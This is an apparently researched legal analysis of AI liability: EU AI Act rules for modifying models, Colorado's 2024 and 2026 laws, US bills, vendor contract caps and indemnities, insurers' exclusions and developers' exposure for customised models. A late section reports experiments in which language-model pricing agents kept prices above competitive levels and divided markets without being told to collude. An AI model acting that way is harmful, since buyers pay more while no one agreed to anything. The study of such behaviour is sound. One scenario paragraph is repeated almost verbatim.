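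Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold of one third is 3 × 10²⁴. If a hiring vendor then fine-tunes the model on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, it processes 300 million tokens. That takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁸ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, about one seventeen-thousandth of the threshold.

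If another company runs a larger project, using 64 chips for 30 days, with each chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40% of that speed, it uses about 6.6 × 10²² operations. It would need to use about 45 times as many to become a provider.

The result can change if the developer keeps its training compute secret and the modifier cannot estimate it. The guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², for any other. If the original model has no systemic risk, the 64-chip project exceeds the threshold and the modifier becomes a provider.

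The high compute threshold spares small companies from documenting every adjustment, as the Commission intended. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a little further training on badly chosen examples can make a model biased or unsafe. The hiring vendor in the example is still answerable for its product. Article 25 has no compute threshold, so a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by writing a paragraph of instructions, even though a month of training may not make it the provider of a model.

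### Fines, dates and the missing claim for damages

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley (2026), a law firm. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 25, which had been due to apply from August 2026. According to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The rest of the Act kept its general start date of 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The duties of model developers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

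A company that breaks the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems or general-purpose models risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities fine the providers and deployers of systems, and the Commission fines model developers. None of the money goes to the person harmed, who can complain to an authority but must sue under other laws for compensation. The new Product Liability Directive covers bodily injury, but not discrimination or purely financial loss.

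The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to fill part of that gap. The directive would have worked through national laws on fault. Courts could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. They would also have presumed a causal link between a company's fault and its AI's output if the claimant proved the fault and showed that the link was reasonably likely. For example, if a rejected job applicant proved that a vendor had skipped a required test for bias, the court could have presumed that the omission led to her low score unless the vendor proved otherwise. She would still have had to show that she was rejected because of the score.

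In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament in charge of the file, objected that withdrawal would leave companies and victims with legal uncertainty and differing national rules. EU equality law eases the burden of proof for a job applicant who sues an employer, but it helps her much less against the employer's software supplier.

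### Colorado's first law, which never took effect

Colorado enacted its first AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), in May 2024. It covered decisions about education, jobs, loans, government services, healthcare, housing, insurance and legal services. Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". A developer had to document its system for deployers and report discrimination it discovered to the attorney general. A deployer had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact every year and let people appeal against adverse decisions.

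In August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. They also considered but did not pass a bill that would have made the developer and deployer jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that resulted from the deployer's use of the system, so that a victim could have collected the whole loss from either. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it in the summer of 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

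Colorado senators introduced a replacement for the state's AI Act on May 1, 2026, and the governor signed it on May 14, after votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law dropped the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, which critics had said would stifle innovation. The duty of care would have given developers a reason to look for bias, whereas the new law requires them to disclose the limitations they know about, which gives them less reason to look for others.

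### Who is a developer under the 2026 law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers software that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about matters such as a job, a home, a loan or healthcare. A ranking can qualify if it affects the outcome. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's new privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover only software that substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's law would therefore cover many tools that California's rules leave out.

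A developer is anyone who sells or licenses covered software, makes a component meant for it, or deliberately changes other software so that it becomes covered. A component maker is exempt if someone built the component into covered software without the maker's actual knowledge. An earlier developer is also exempt if an unaffiliated company modified its product in a way that changed the product's intended use.

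Colorado's law also excludes technology that answers questions or generates content in natural language, provided that its acceptable-use policy prohibits using the output in consequential decisions and nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for them. Because the second condition refers to "a person" rather than the developer, an employer that sets up a chatbot to screen applicants seems to bring the chatbot back under the law. The chatbot's maker would still owe the employer no documents, because the disclosure duties apply only when someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the product for such decisions and, elsewhere in the same section, depend on its intended and contracted uses. Much therefore depends on the developer's terms, as it does in Europe.

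A developer covered by the law must tell deployers the software's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and explain how to monitor the software and review its output. The developer must also report significant updates and keep records for three years.

The deployer must notify people that it uses the software. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must explain the software's role and how to request more information, including the developer's name. People can also ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. The developer's name may be the most useful part for a rejected applicant or borrower, since American law otherwise seldom requires anyone to disclose who built the model.

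Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year's work, which funds less than half of one full-time post.

### Sharing fault between developer and deployer

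Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 provides that a developer or a deployer "may be held liable" in a lawsuit under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and that the court must allocate fault between them. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, marketed, configured or contracted for, and that the software materially influenced the decision.

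Suppose a rejected tenant wins $100,000, and the court finds the screening company 60% at fault and the landlord 40%. If each owes only its own share and the landlord is bankrupt, the tenant collects $60,000. Under the joint liability that legislators considered in 2025, she could have collected the full $100,000 from the screening company. The 2026 law does not create joint liability, though it preserves any joint liability that existing law allows.

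This approach could change cases like Arroyo's, in which CoreLogic owed nothing on the housing claim because the landlord had chosen the settings. A Colorado court could find that the landlord used the product as the vendor intended, and then consider the landlord's choices when assigning each party a percentage of fault. The law would not alter claims under the federal Fair Housing Act.

Whether the law makes anyone newly liable is less clear. It states twice that it creates no new private right of action, and a vendor would argue that a plaintiff must first show that the older anti-discrimination law covers software companies. The plaintiff would answer that the phrase "may be held liable" would then add nothing for developers. Another subsection preserves liability "separate and apart from liability under this section", which also suggests that the section itself imposes some. No court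 has decided the question because the law has not taken effect. The law also voids certain contracts that would shift a company's liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other party.

### Rules still in draft

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027. He proposed a draft on August 11, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), introduces the "midstream developer", a company that builds someone else's covered software into its own product. In the draft's example, a company builds an application on third-party language models and sells it to customers who add their own data. The company would have to obtain the model developers'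 documentation "to the extent possible" and pass it on. But if a model's developer never intended it for decisions the law covers, there may be no documentation to obtain.

The department issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The department had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw (2026) objected for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this offer does not bind later enforcement. The consumer groups EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked for stronger rules. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI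 could delay the law, but on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as its start date.

### Proposals in Washington

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products, which would settle a question that divides American courts. An injured person could sue the developer in federal court for a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product. A deployer that substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it could be liable as a developer. The act counts financial injury as harm, whereas the European directive does not cover financial injury alone. The bill would also let states adopt stronger protections.

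Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.AI and Google over her son's death, testified at a Senate hearing that same month. Supporters argue that liability would make companies test their systems before release, as it does with carmakers. Opponents say that developers cannot foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose model, and that the cost of lawsuits would fall hardest on small and open-source developers. The bill's rule on modification addresses part of that objection. A vendor in Workday's position might still avoid liability, because an applicant would have to show that a biased ranking is a product defect.

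The RISE Act, which Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from civil suits when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in serving clients. In return, developers would have to publish, and keep current, documentation of the model's abilities and limits and the instructions that shape its behaviour. Reckless or fraudulent developers would get no protection. Lummis argues that a professional who knows a tool's weaknesses is best placed to decide when to trust it. But a doctor may read every published limitation and still be unable to detect an error in a particular answer, and the patient could then sue only the doctor. The Act would not help most vendors in the hiring and housing cases, because recruiters and leasing agents are not usually licensed professionals of this kind.

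Other proposals would override state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the White House also asked Congress to act. In March 2026 it recommended barring states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, while leaving states free to enforce general laws such as those on fraud. In a further proposal in July, the administration singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

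Supporters of a national rule argue that developers sell one model everywhere and cannot follow fifty sets of requirements. Opponents object that Congress would remove the states' protections without enacting any of its own. If Congress adopted the March wording, vendors and plaintiffs would probably disagree about the meaning of "third party's unlawful conduct". CoreLogic would argue that the landlord refused the tenant. A plaintiff suing Workday in California would argue that the vendor's own scoring was the unlawful act, which is how Judge Lin read California's employment law.

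## Contracts, indemnities and insurance

Unless a law like Colorado's overrides them, contracts between vendors and clients usually decide who bears the loss in the end. If a court orders a landlord to pay a tenant $50,000 over a faulty screening score, and the landlord's contract caps the vendor's liability at $4,000, the landlord can recover only $4,000 from the vendor. The cap does not bind the tenant, who is not a party to the contract and, if housing law applied to the vendor, could have sued it for the full amount. But if the landlord had promised to indemnify the vendor, meaning to cover its legal losses, the vendor could then have recovered that money from the landlord.

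The contract between the vendor and its client affects who finally pays, but not whether the tenant can sue. This may change if she had to accept the vendor's own terms, for example to open an account on its website, because those terms may require arbitration.

### Caps and warranties

Workday publishes its terms for customers who buy through resellers, and the foundation model developers OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs for business customers. Large customers may have negotiated different terms.

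Anthropic, OpenAI and Workday all cap their liability at roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement apply the cap to both sides, while Workday's clause caps only Workday's liability. All three companies lift the cap for their indemnities, and OpenAI and Workday also lift it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI's exceptions have the same wording in its agreement of January 1, 2026, according to *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms.

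The contracts also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. An employer that paid damages to a rejected applicant might therefore recover nothing from its vendor if the vendor persuaded an arbitrator or judge that the payment was an indirect loss.

A warranty is a promise about the product. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and does not promise that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". OpenAI and Workday promise that their services will largely match the documentation. If Workday breaks that promise, the customer's only remedy is to end the service. Workday separately promises to "comply with all Laws" in performing the agreement, and Anthropic promises to obey the laws that apply to providing its services. Neither promises that the customer's use will be lawful. But if a court held that Workday's own scoring broke discrimination law, an employer could argue that Workday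 had also broken its contract, and could recover up to a year's fees.

### Indemnities in both directions

The indemnities these companies give cover only intellectual property. Microsoft, Adobe, Google and others were already offering this protection for AI outputs when Anthropic joined them in late 2023, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Anthropic will defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of the service, or the outputs, infringed someone's rights. The promise also covers claims about the data Anthropic used to train the model.

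The conditions on indemnities matter most to companies that build products. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, the indemnity for outputs does not apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with non-OpenAI products. It also does not apply if the customer ignored a relevant filter, should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or had no right to use its fine-tuning files. If a marketing firm published a model's text unchanged and a novelist sued over copied passages, OpenAI would normally have to defend the firm. If an editor had reworked the text first, OpenAI could refuse, even if the copied passages came straight from the model. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower, applying only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the customer's changes.

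Customers make broader promises in return. The May 2025 agreement requires them to indemnify OpenAI for claims related to "Customer Applications", the products they build on its models. If a job applicant sued OpenAI over a hiring product, the product's maker would have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages, without a cap. A start-up that spends $30,000 a year on the model could owe OpenAI $2 million for such a claim. But if the start-up lost $2 million because of a flaw in the model, it could normally recover no more than $30,000.

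Anthropic's customers must indemnify it for claims related to their inputs, which in a hiring product would include CVs. The indemnity does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law. Workday's customers indemnify it for claims arising from "Customer Content". If Workday invoked that clause over a discrimination claim, the employer would answer that the claim arose from Workday's scoring, not from the applicant's file.

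Courts may refuse to enforce an indemnity for discrimination. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), an apartment developer had settled claims that its buildings were inaccessible to disabled people, and it tried to recover the cost from its architect. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim because a developer that could pass on all its liability would have less reason to obey the law. By the same reasoning, neither a landlord nor a tenant-screening company could pass all of its liability to the other.

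### Audit rights and use restrictions

A client that cannot negotiate a better cap could try to find flaws early, but the standard audit rights are not designed for that. OpenAI supplies an independent auditor's report on its security at most once a year. According to *The Universal Framework*, Workday's guide to its contracts, Workday offers similar reports for free and sells customers the chance to review its data security, privacy and related operations. These reports and reviews do not give an employer the right to test whether the software ranks older applicants lower.

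Use restrictions limit what a client may do with the software. OpenAI forbids customers to use its services in ways that break the law or violate other people's rights, and Anthropic requires them to follow its usage policy and answer reasonable questions about compliance. A customer that breaks these rules can lose access and must indemnify the developer for resulting claims. A developer sued over a medical-advice app could also cite a restriction to argue that it did not foresee that use. OpenAI, for example, states in its terms that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness. That statement would help it less in a case about ChatGPT for Healthcare, which the same terms cover and which OpenAI expects clinicians to use with their own judgment when making decisions about patients.

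### Where the 88% and 17% figures come from

*AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring and Sevener, 2025), by two lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability and only 17% give warranties of regulatory compliance. It attributes the figures to "a recent study". They match those in Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article on Stanford Law School's website that uses data from TermScout, a company that rates the fairness of technology contracts.

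Mack compared "a sampling of contracts from various AI vendors" with ordinary agreements for online software. She did not give the number of AI contracts or explain how she or TermScout chose them. She thanked TermScout for access to data from thousands of agreements, but those were IT services agreements in general. The percentages therefore may not represent the market.

The comparison makes the first figure much less striking, since 81% of the ordinary software contracts also capped the vendor's liability. The second gap is larger, with 17% of the AI contracts committing the vendor to comply with all applicable laws, against 36% of the others. The article also reports that 17% of the AI contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation, against 42% of the others. Loring and Sevener added that caps are often set at monthly subscription fees, a claim that does not appear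 in Mack's article. Workday, OpenAI and Anthropic all use 12 months of fees.

A vendor's promise to obey the law also gives the client less protection than it seems to. Workday's and Anthropic's promises might both count towards the 17%, but neither would make the vendor pay the client's whole loss.

### Insurers' exclusions

An indemnity is worth only what the company giving it can pay, which often depends on its insurance. Older policies seldom mentioned AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy could cover a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology errors-and-omissions policy could cover harm from faulty software.

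Insurers began to withdraw some of this cover in 2025. The Financial Times reported that November that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of Verisk that writes standard policy wording, then issued three exclusions for generative AI, dated January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, applies to commercial general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries and property damage that a business causes to others. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the insurance agents' association Big I, the forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". An insurer might argue that this definition includes software that scores tenants, because a score is a "response".

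Insurers choose whether to add the forms. By July 2026, a growing number of insurers were filing with state regulators to use the exclusions, according to Insurance Journal (2026). A filing lets an insurer use a form but does not show how many policies contain it.

The exclusions would change little for Workday or SafeRent, because general liability policies seldom cover discrimination. They matter more for a start-up that sells a medical-advice app. If its policy excludes generative AI and a patient is seriously injured, the start-up may be unable to pay her or to honour its promise to indemnify the model's developer. She would then have more reason to sue the developer, which could bear the loss despite the indemnity.

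### A flaw that nobody has a reason to fix

Suppose a vendor has 200 clients, and a flaw in its software will cost each of them $60,000 in liability to the people it harms, or $12 million in total. The vendor could spend $2 million to fix the flaw for every client, or each client could spend $100,000 to work around it. The contracts cap the vendor's liability to each client at $5,000.

Suppose a flaw in a vendor's software would cost each of 200 clients $60,000, or $12 million in total. No client will spend $100,000 to avoid that loss. The vendor could prevent all the harm for $2 million, but it faces claims of at most $5,000 per client, or $1 million in total. So nobody fixes the flaw, although the vendor could save the clients $12 million by spending $2 million.

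The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party in the vendor's position the "cheapest cost avoider" and argued that the law should generally place the loss on that party. Direct liability does this by letting injured people claim from the vendor, regardless of any cap it agreed with its clients. The vendor need not bear the whole loss, because it will pay for the fix once it expects to lose more than $2 million, one sixth of the total.

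| Who is liable | Most the vendor can lose | Does it pay $2 million for the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Clients only, with a $5,000 cap on their claims against the vendor | $1 million | No |
| Clients only, with a $12,000 cap | $2.4 million | Yes |
| Vendor, directly, for a quarter of the harm | At least $3 million | Yes |
| Vendor, directly, for all the harm | $12 million | Yes |
| Vendor, directly, for all the harm, but clients must indemnify it | Whatever the clients fail to reimburse | Only if it expects that to exceed $2 million |

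The last row shows why a legislature that makes vendors directly liable may also need to limit indemnities. If clients can pay and courts enforce their promises to indemnify, the vendor bears no more of the loss than it did before.

If the $5,000 cap represents a year's fees, these clients bring in only $1 million a year, so the fix costs two years' revenue from them. A vendor with few assets might leave the flaw in place and go bankrupt if the claims arrived. Insurance would help injured people to collect, and an insurer facing $12 million in claims could make the fix a condition of cover, but a policy that excludes AI provides neither protection.

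### Whether clients could solve this themselves

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if parties can bargain with little time or expense, they will reach the efficient result whoever is initially liable. Each client could pay the vendor $10,000 towards the fix and avoid a net loss of $55,000. Clients sometimes get better terms. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) used an earlier TermScout sample that included 289 negotiated agreements, 880 vendors' forms and 117 customers' forms. Workday accepts uncapped liability for certain data breach costs, and several developers introduced copyright indemnities within months of one another. These concessions suggest that competition improves terms for risks that buyers already worry about.

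Bargaining works less well on a flaw that clients cannot see. A client is unlikely to pay $10,000 to fix a bias it has no way to measure, and it may hope that others will pay, since every client gets the improved software. Small clients also have little leverage. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) offers clauses that favour the customer, but warns that customers who cannot negotiate may have to consider how much risk they can tolerate. Switching vendors can also take time. Workday, for example, sells multi-year subscriptions that customers cannot end early for convenience. Clients bargain only over losses they expect to bear, so if most rejected applicants never sue, neither side has a financial reason to consider the harm to them.

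A second objection is that clients know their own use best. In the CoreLogic case, the landlord chose which criminal records to count. If the harm in the example came from a setting that each client could change for $500, clients could prevent it more cheaply than the vendor, and their own liability would be enough to make them do so. Making the vendor pay for everything could leave clients with no reason to check their settings. This is a good argument for dividing liability according to who controls the cause, but it does not help a vendor whose clients cannot change the formula.

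Vendors would also raise prices. Spreading the $2 million fix over five years would add $2,000 a year to each client's $5,000 fee, an increase of 40%. On average the clients would gain far more than that, but one that expected only $1,000 in claims would pay for protection it hardly needs, and might leave. The objection is strongest when the flaw is expensive to remove. If the fix cost $15 million, the vendor would pay the $12 million in claims instead and charge each client about $60,000 more, plus its legal costs. The clients would be no better off than when they were liable themselves, and the software would still have the flaw.

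## Foundation models that deployers customise

When a vendor builds its product on another company's model, the model's developer becomes a possible defendant alongside the vendor and its client. Suppose a hospital screens job applicants with a product that a small software company built on a large language model licensed from a developer. A Black accountant applies, and the product scores her CV 52 out of 100. The hospital interviews only applicants who score at least 70, so it rejects her that night. She later obtains evidence that the product scores Black applicants lower than equally qualified white ones.

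She can sue the hospital. In a court that follows Judge Lin's rulings on Workday, she can probably also sue the software company as the hospital's agent. Her chances against the developer depend on its part in the product:

- The developer may only have sold access to its model over the internet, for which the software company wrote instructions.
- It may also have trained the model further, on its own servers, using the hospital's past hiring decisions.
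- Its engineers may have helped to build the product.
- It may have published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, for the software company to download and run on its own computers.

Courts have given little direct guidance on these arrangements. The closest case is *Garcia*, in which Google faced a claim as the maker of a component, but the court ruled only on whether the complaint was legally sufficient. The answers for the hospital's product are therefore predictions.

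### Access to a model and a page of instructions

The software company instructs the model to compare each CV with the job description and return a score with two sentences of reasons. The model runs on the developer's servers, but the developer's staff have never heard of the hospital.

Lin asked whether an employer had delegated a traditional hiring function. The hospital delegated such a function to the software company. American agency law recognises subagents, whom an agent appoints to do part of the principal's work, so the accountant could argue that the software company had passed the screening on to the developer. But an agent must consent, and the developer can hardly consent to a task it does not know it has been given. A developer that sells the same access to everyone on standard terms is probably not the hospital's agent.

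Lin's comparison with a spreadsheet does not completely rule out the developer's liability. A spreadsheet's maker takes no part in hiring because the employer supplies the rule. A model told to reject anyone without an accounting licence also just applies a rule it is given, but a model asked to rate "leadership potential" has to use a standard that comes from the developer's training. The software company is still the more natural defendant, because it chose to ask such an open question and sold the answer as a hiring score.

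The Fair Credit Reporting Act probably does not apply to the developer either. The model arguably evaluates information about the accountant, but the developer runs it to answer whatever customers ask, not to supply reports on people. The developer's position is weaker if the product uses the developer's search tool to look her up on the web, because the score would then rest partly on information the developer had gathered about her.

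If the client were a bank, the developer would not be a creditor, since it sets no loan terms and does not know the cut-off. If the client were a landlord, the Second Circuit's direct-cause rule would protect the developer, because the software company and the landlord both acted between the model's answer and the refusal. Claims that the developer knowingly assisted discrimination would fail unless it had learned what this customer was doing.

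Product liability would matter only if someone suffered a physical injury. Suppose the hospital also uses the model to sort emergency patients, and a man having a heart attack waits six hours. Like the patient in the medical-app example, he would have to show that the model itself was defective, because the developer sold only ordinary access.

### Training on the hospital's past decisions

The software company now uploads the files of 20,000 past applicants, each marked "interviewed" or "rejected", and the developer's automated service trains a private copy of the model to predict the mark. If the hospital interviewed 30% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants with similar qualifications, the copy will tend to reproduce that gap. Deleting race from the files may not remove the gap, because colleges and addresses can reveal much of the same information. Massachusetts made a similar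 complaint about the student lender Earnest, whose later model partly copied its underwriters' discretionary decisions.

Lin excluded applicants from the Workday collective if the software had screened them only on the employer's own criteria. The developer would argue that its service also only applied the hospital's preferences. The accountant would answer that nobody at the hospital ever wrote down or approved the criteria it applied. Her answer is stronger against the software company, which proposed the training and chose the files, than against a developer whose service treats every customer's files alike.

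A developer that hosts a model customised to do one job for one employer finds it harder to say that it didn't know how the model was being used. What its staff saw would matter a great deal. A support engineer who opened the training files to fix an error may have learned that the customer was building a hiring tool, and perhaps that the customer's past decisions looked discriminatory.

The developer's position would also change if it used one employer's records to score another's applicants. It would then be assembling information on applicants from several sources for other companies' decisions, which is close to what a consumer reporting agency does. In the emergency-room version, the developer could not easily blame a later modification for the man's injury, because it made the modification itself. In the EU, this much training would not make the software company the provider of a new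 model, though it would still be the provider of the hiring system.

### Engineers who help to build the product

If the software company is a valuable customer, the developer may send two engineers for three months to write the scoring instructions, choose the training examples and recommend a cut-off of 70. The developer has then done much of what Workday allegedly did for its customers. If the developer also keeps running and adjusting the product for the hospital, a court could well find that it is the hospital's agent. The accountant would then not need to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

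The outcome depends on what the engineers did and when. Engineers who only repaired a faulty connection did the same work as any supplier's support staff. If they left before the hospital bought the product, it is difficult to say that they ever acted on the hospital's behalf. The accountant would need their e-mails and design documents, which she could obtain only if her claim survived a motion to dismiss.

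This arrangement also strengthens most of the other claims. A developer that recommends a lender's cut-off and revises it every month arguably participates in credit decisions. In a housing case, the plaintiff could argue that the landlord was a conduit for a policy that originated with the developer. That argument failed against CoreLogic on the facts. If the engineers found the racial gap in their own tests and delivered the product anyway, the developer would have had the knowledge and given the substantial assistance that an aiding claim requires. The injured patient could show that the developer took part in integrating the model, though he would still have to prove that the integration caused the defect.

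### Published weights

A developer that publishes its weights has no logs of what the software company does, cannot withdraw the company's copy and may never learn that the hospital exists. Chang argues that there is no agency relationship, because the employer and the publisher never agreed that one would act for the other. The developer resembles Sony, whose contact with the buyers of its video recorders ended with the sale. A patient with a physical injury could still argue that the weights were defective on release, unless an exemption such as the EU's for non-commercial open-source software applies.

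The developer loses this protection if it does more than publish the model, for example by advertising a version for hiring or selling support to the software company. These tests also give a publisher little legal reason to look for bias before release, even though release is its last chance to prevent the harm. A developer that runs its own model can correct a flaw for every customer at once, but a publisher cannot correct copies that others have already downloaded.

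| Test | Access and instructions | Further training on the developer's servers | Engineers help to build | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's agent | Unlikely | Unlikely, but a closer case | Probable if the developer also helps to run the product | No |
| Consumer reporting agency | Unlikely, unless its search tool adds information | Unlikely, unless it combines employers' records | Unlikely, unless it adds information | No |
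| Creditor, or direct cause of a refusal of housing | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | No |
| Causing or knowingly assisting a violation | Unlikely | Possible if staff saw the problem | Probable if the engineers knew of the bias | Unlikely |
| Component maker, for physical injury | Only if the model itself is defective | Possible | Probable if the integration caused the defect | Only if the weights are defective |
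| Deciding fact | Whether the developer knew what this customer was doing | Who chose the data and what the developer's staff saw | Who designed the scoring rule | Whether the developer did more than publish |

### Competing sellers who consult the same model

In the hiring example, the accountant can at least identify a violation. Competing sellers who consult the same model may raise prices without committing one. Suppose three hotels each ask a model what to charge, giving it only their own figures and their rivals' advertised rates. Nobody pools confidential data, whereas the guests in Atlantic City allege that Cendyn did.

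Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products and both used language models to set their prices in each of 300 rounds. Before each round, each model received its firm's costs, sales and profits, both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, and its own notes from the previous round. The researchers instructed the models in everyday language to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating. The two models could communicate only through their prices.

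The economists ran the main experiment on GPT-4 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its own price. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed profit than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. In February 2026 the economists repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2. The average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive price of 1.47. The monopoly price was 1.92.

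To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced the model's notes. Prices rose when the new notes recommended avoiding a price war and fell when they recommended undercutting the competitor. The notes' advice to avoid a price war was therefore part of the cause. Telling the models to prefer early profits hardly changed the average price (1.685 instead of 1.689), although economic theory predicts that sellers who care less about the future will compete harder.

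Later work suggests that the effect depends on the market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model, and also found prices 22% above the competitive level when two sellers both planned for the long term. The increase fell to 10% when one seller cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its competitor's past prices. It was 36% with three long-term sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. In the GPT-4 experiment, prices stayed high even when the two firms used different instructions, but the firms still had the same goal. The risk is probably greatest in small markets where sellers with similar goals use similar tools.

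The design of the pricing tool also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and prices should fall almost to cost. Models that set a price every round from the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high. Models that received a summary of their own results and revised their pricing plan only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. The company that builds the tool chooses between these designs, so the model's developer can argue that it did not cause the high prices. That argument is weaker for developers that publish blueprints for sales agents, which Bichler and colleagues say some AI vendors now do.

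Models can also restrict competition without raising a particular price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that models deciding how much of several goods to sell ended up dividing the market between them. Human competitors who agreed to divide a market would commit one of the clearest antitrust offences.

The Third Circuit's reasoning in the Atlantic City case would probably not cover any of these experiments. Judge McKee distinguished Cendyn's alleged pooling from competitors who use the same software independently. He also accepted that a few sellers in a concentrated market can keep prices high by watching one another, without agreeing to anything, much as the simulated firms did.

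A developer could create a form of pooling by training its next model on confidential prices that competing hotels had typed in. The model might then use one hotel's plans in advising another. The guests would still have to show that the hotels understood this and relied on it. Fish and colleagues used a service that did not train on their requests, which ruled out this kind of pooling.

If there is no agreement, buyers could pay a fifth more and have nobody to sue. Fish and colleagues describe a careful merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it will collude and is assured that it won't. They also quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department antitrust official, who warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a company that has made no agreement has not broken section 1 of the Sherman Act. California's new pricing law would help the buyers only if they could prove a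 conspiracy or coercion.

### Usage policies and monitoring as evidence of knowledge

SafeRent designed a score for landlords and could predict how they would use it. A foundation model developer sells one model for thousands of uses and learns about a particular use mainly from the requests that pass through its servers.

A developer can cite a usage policy that forbids discrimination as evidence that it did not want customers to discriminate, but a plaintiff can cite the same policy as evidence that the developer foresaw some would try. Under *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, that general awareness is not enough to make the developer an accomplice.

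A developer may know only that some customers misuse its model, but it can learn which ones by monitoring them. Suppose an automated filter flags an instruction to mark down everyone who graduated before 1995. If an employee reads the alert and leaves the account open, the developer knows which customer is screening out older people and how. It is less clear what the developer knows if no human reads the alert. Ignoring thousands of alerts might amount to recklessness under a law such as the False Claims Act, but it would not show that the developer intended the violation, as *Cox* requires in copyright cases.

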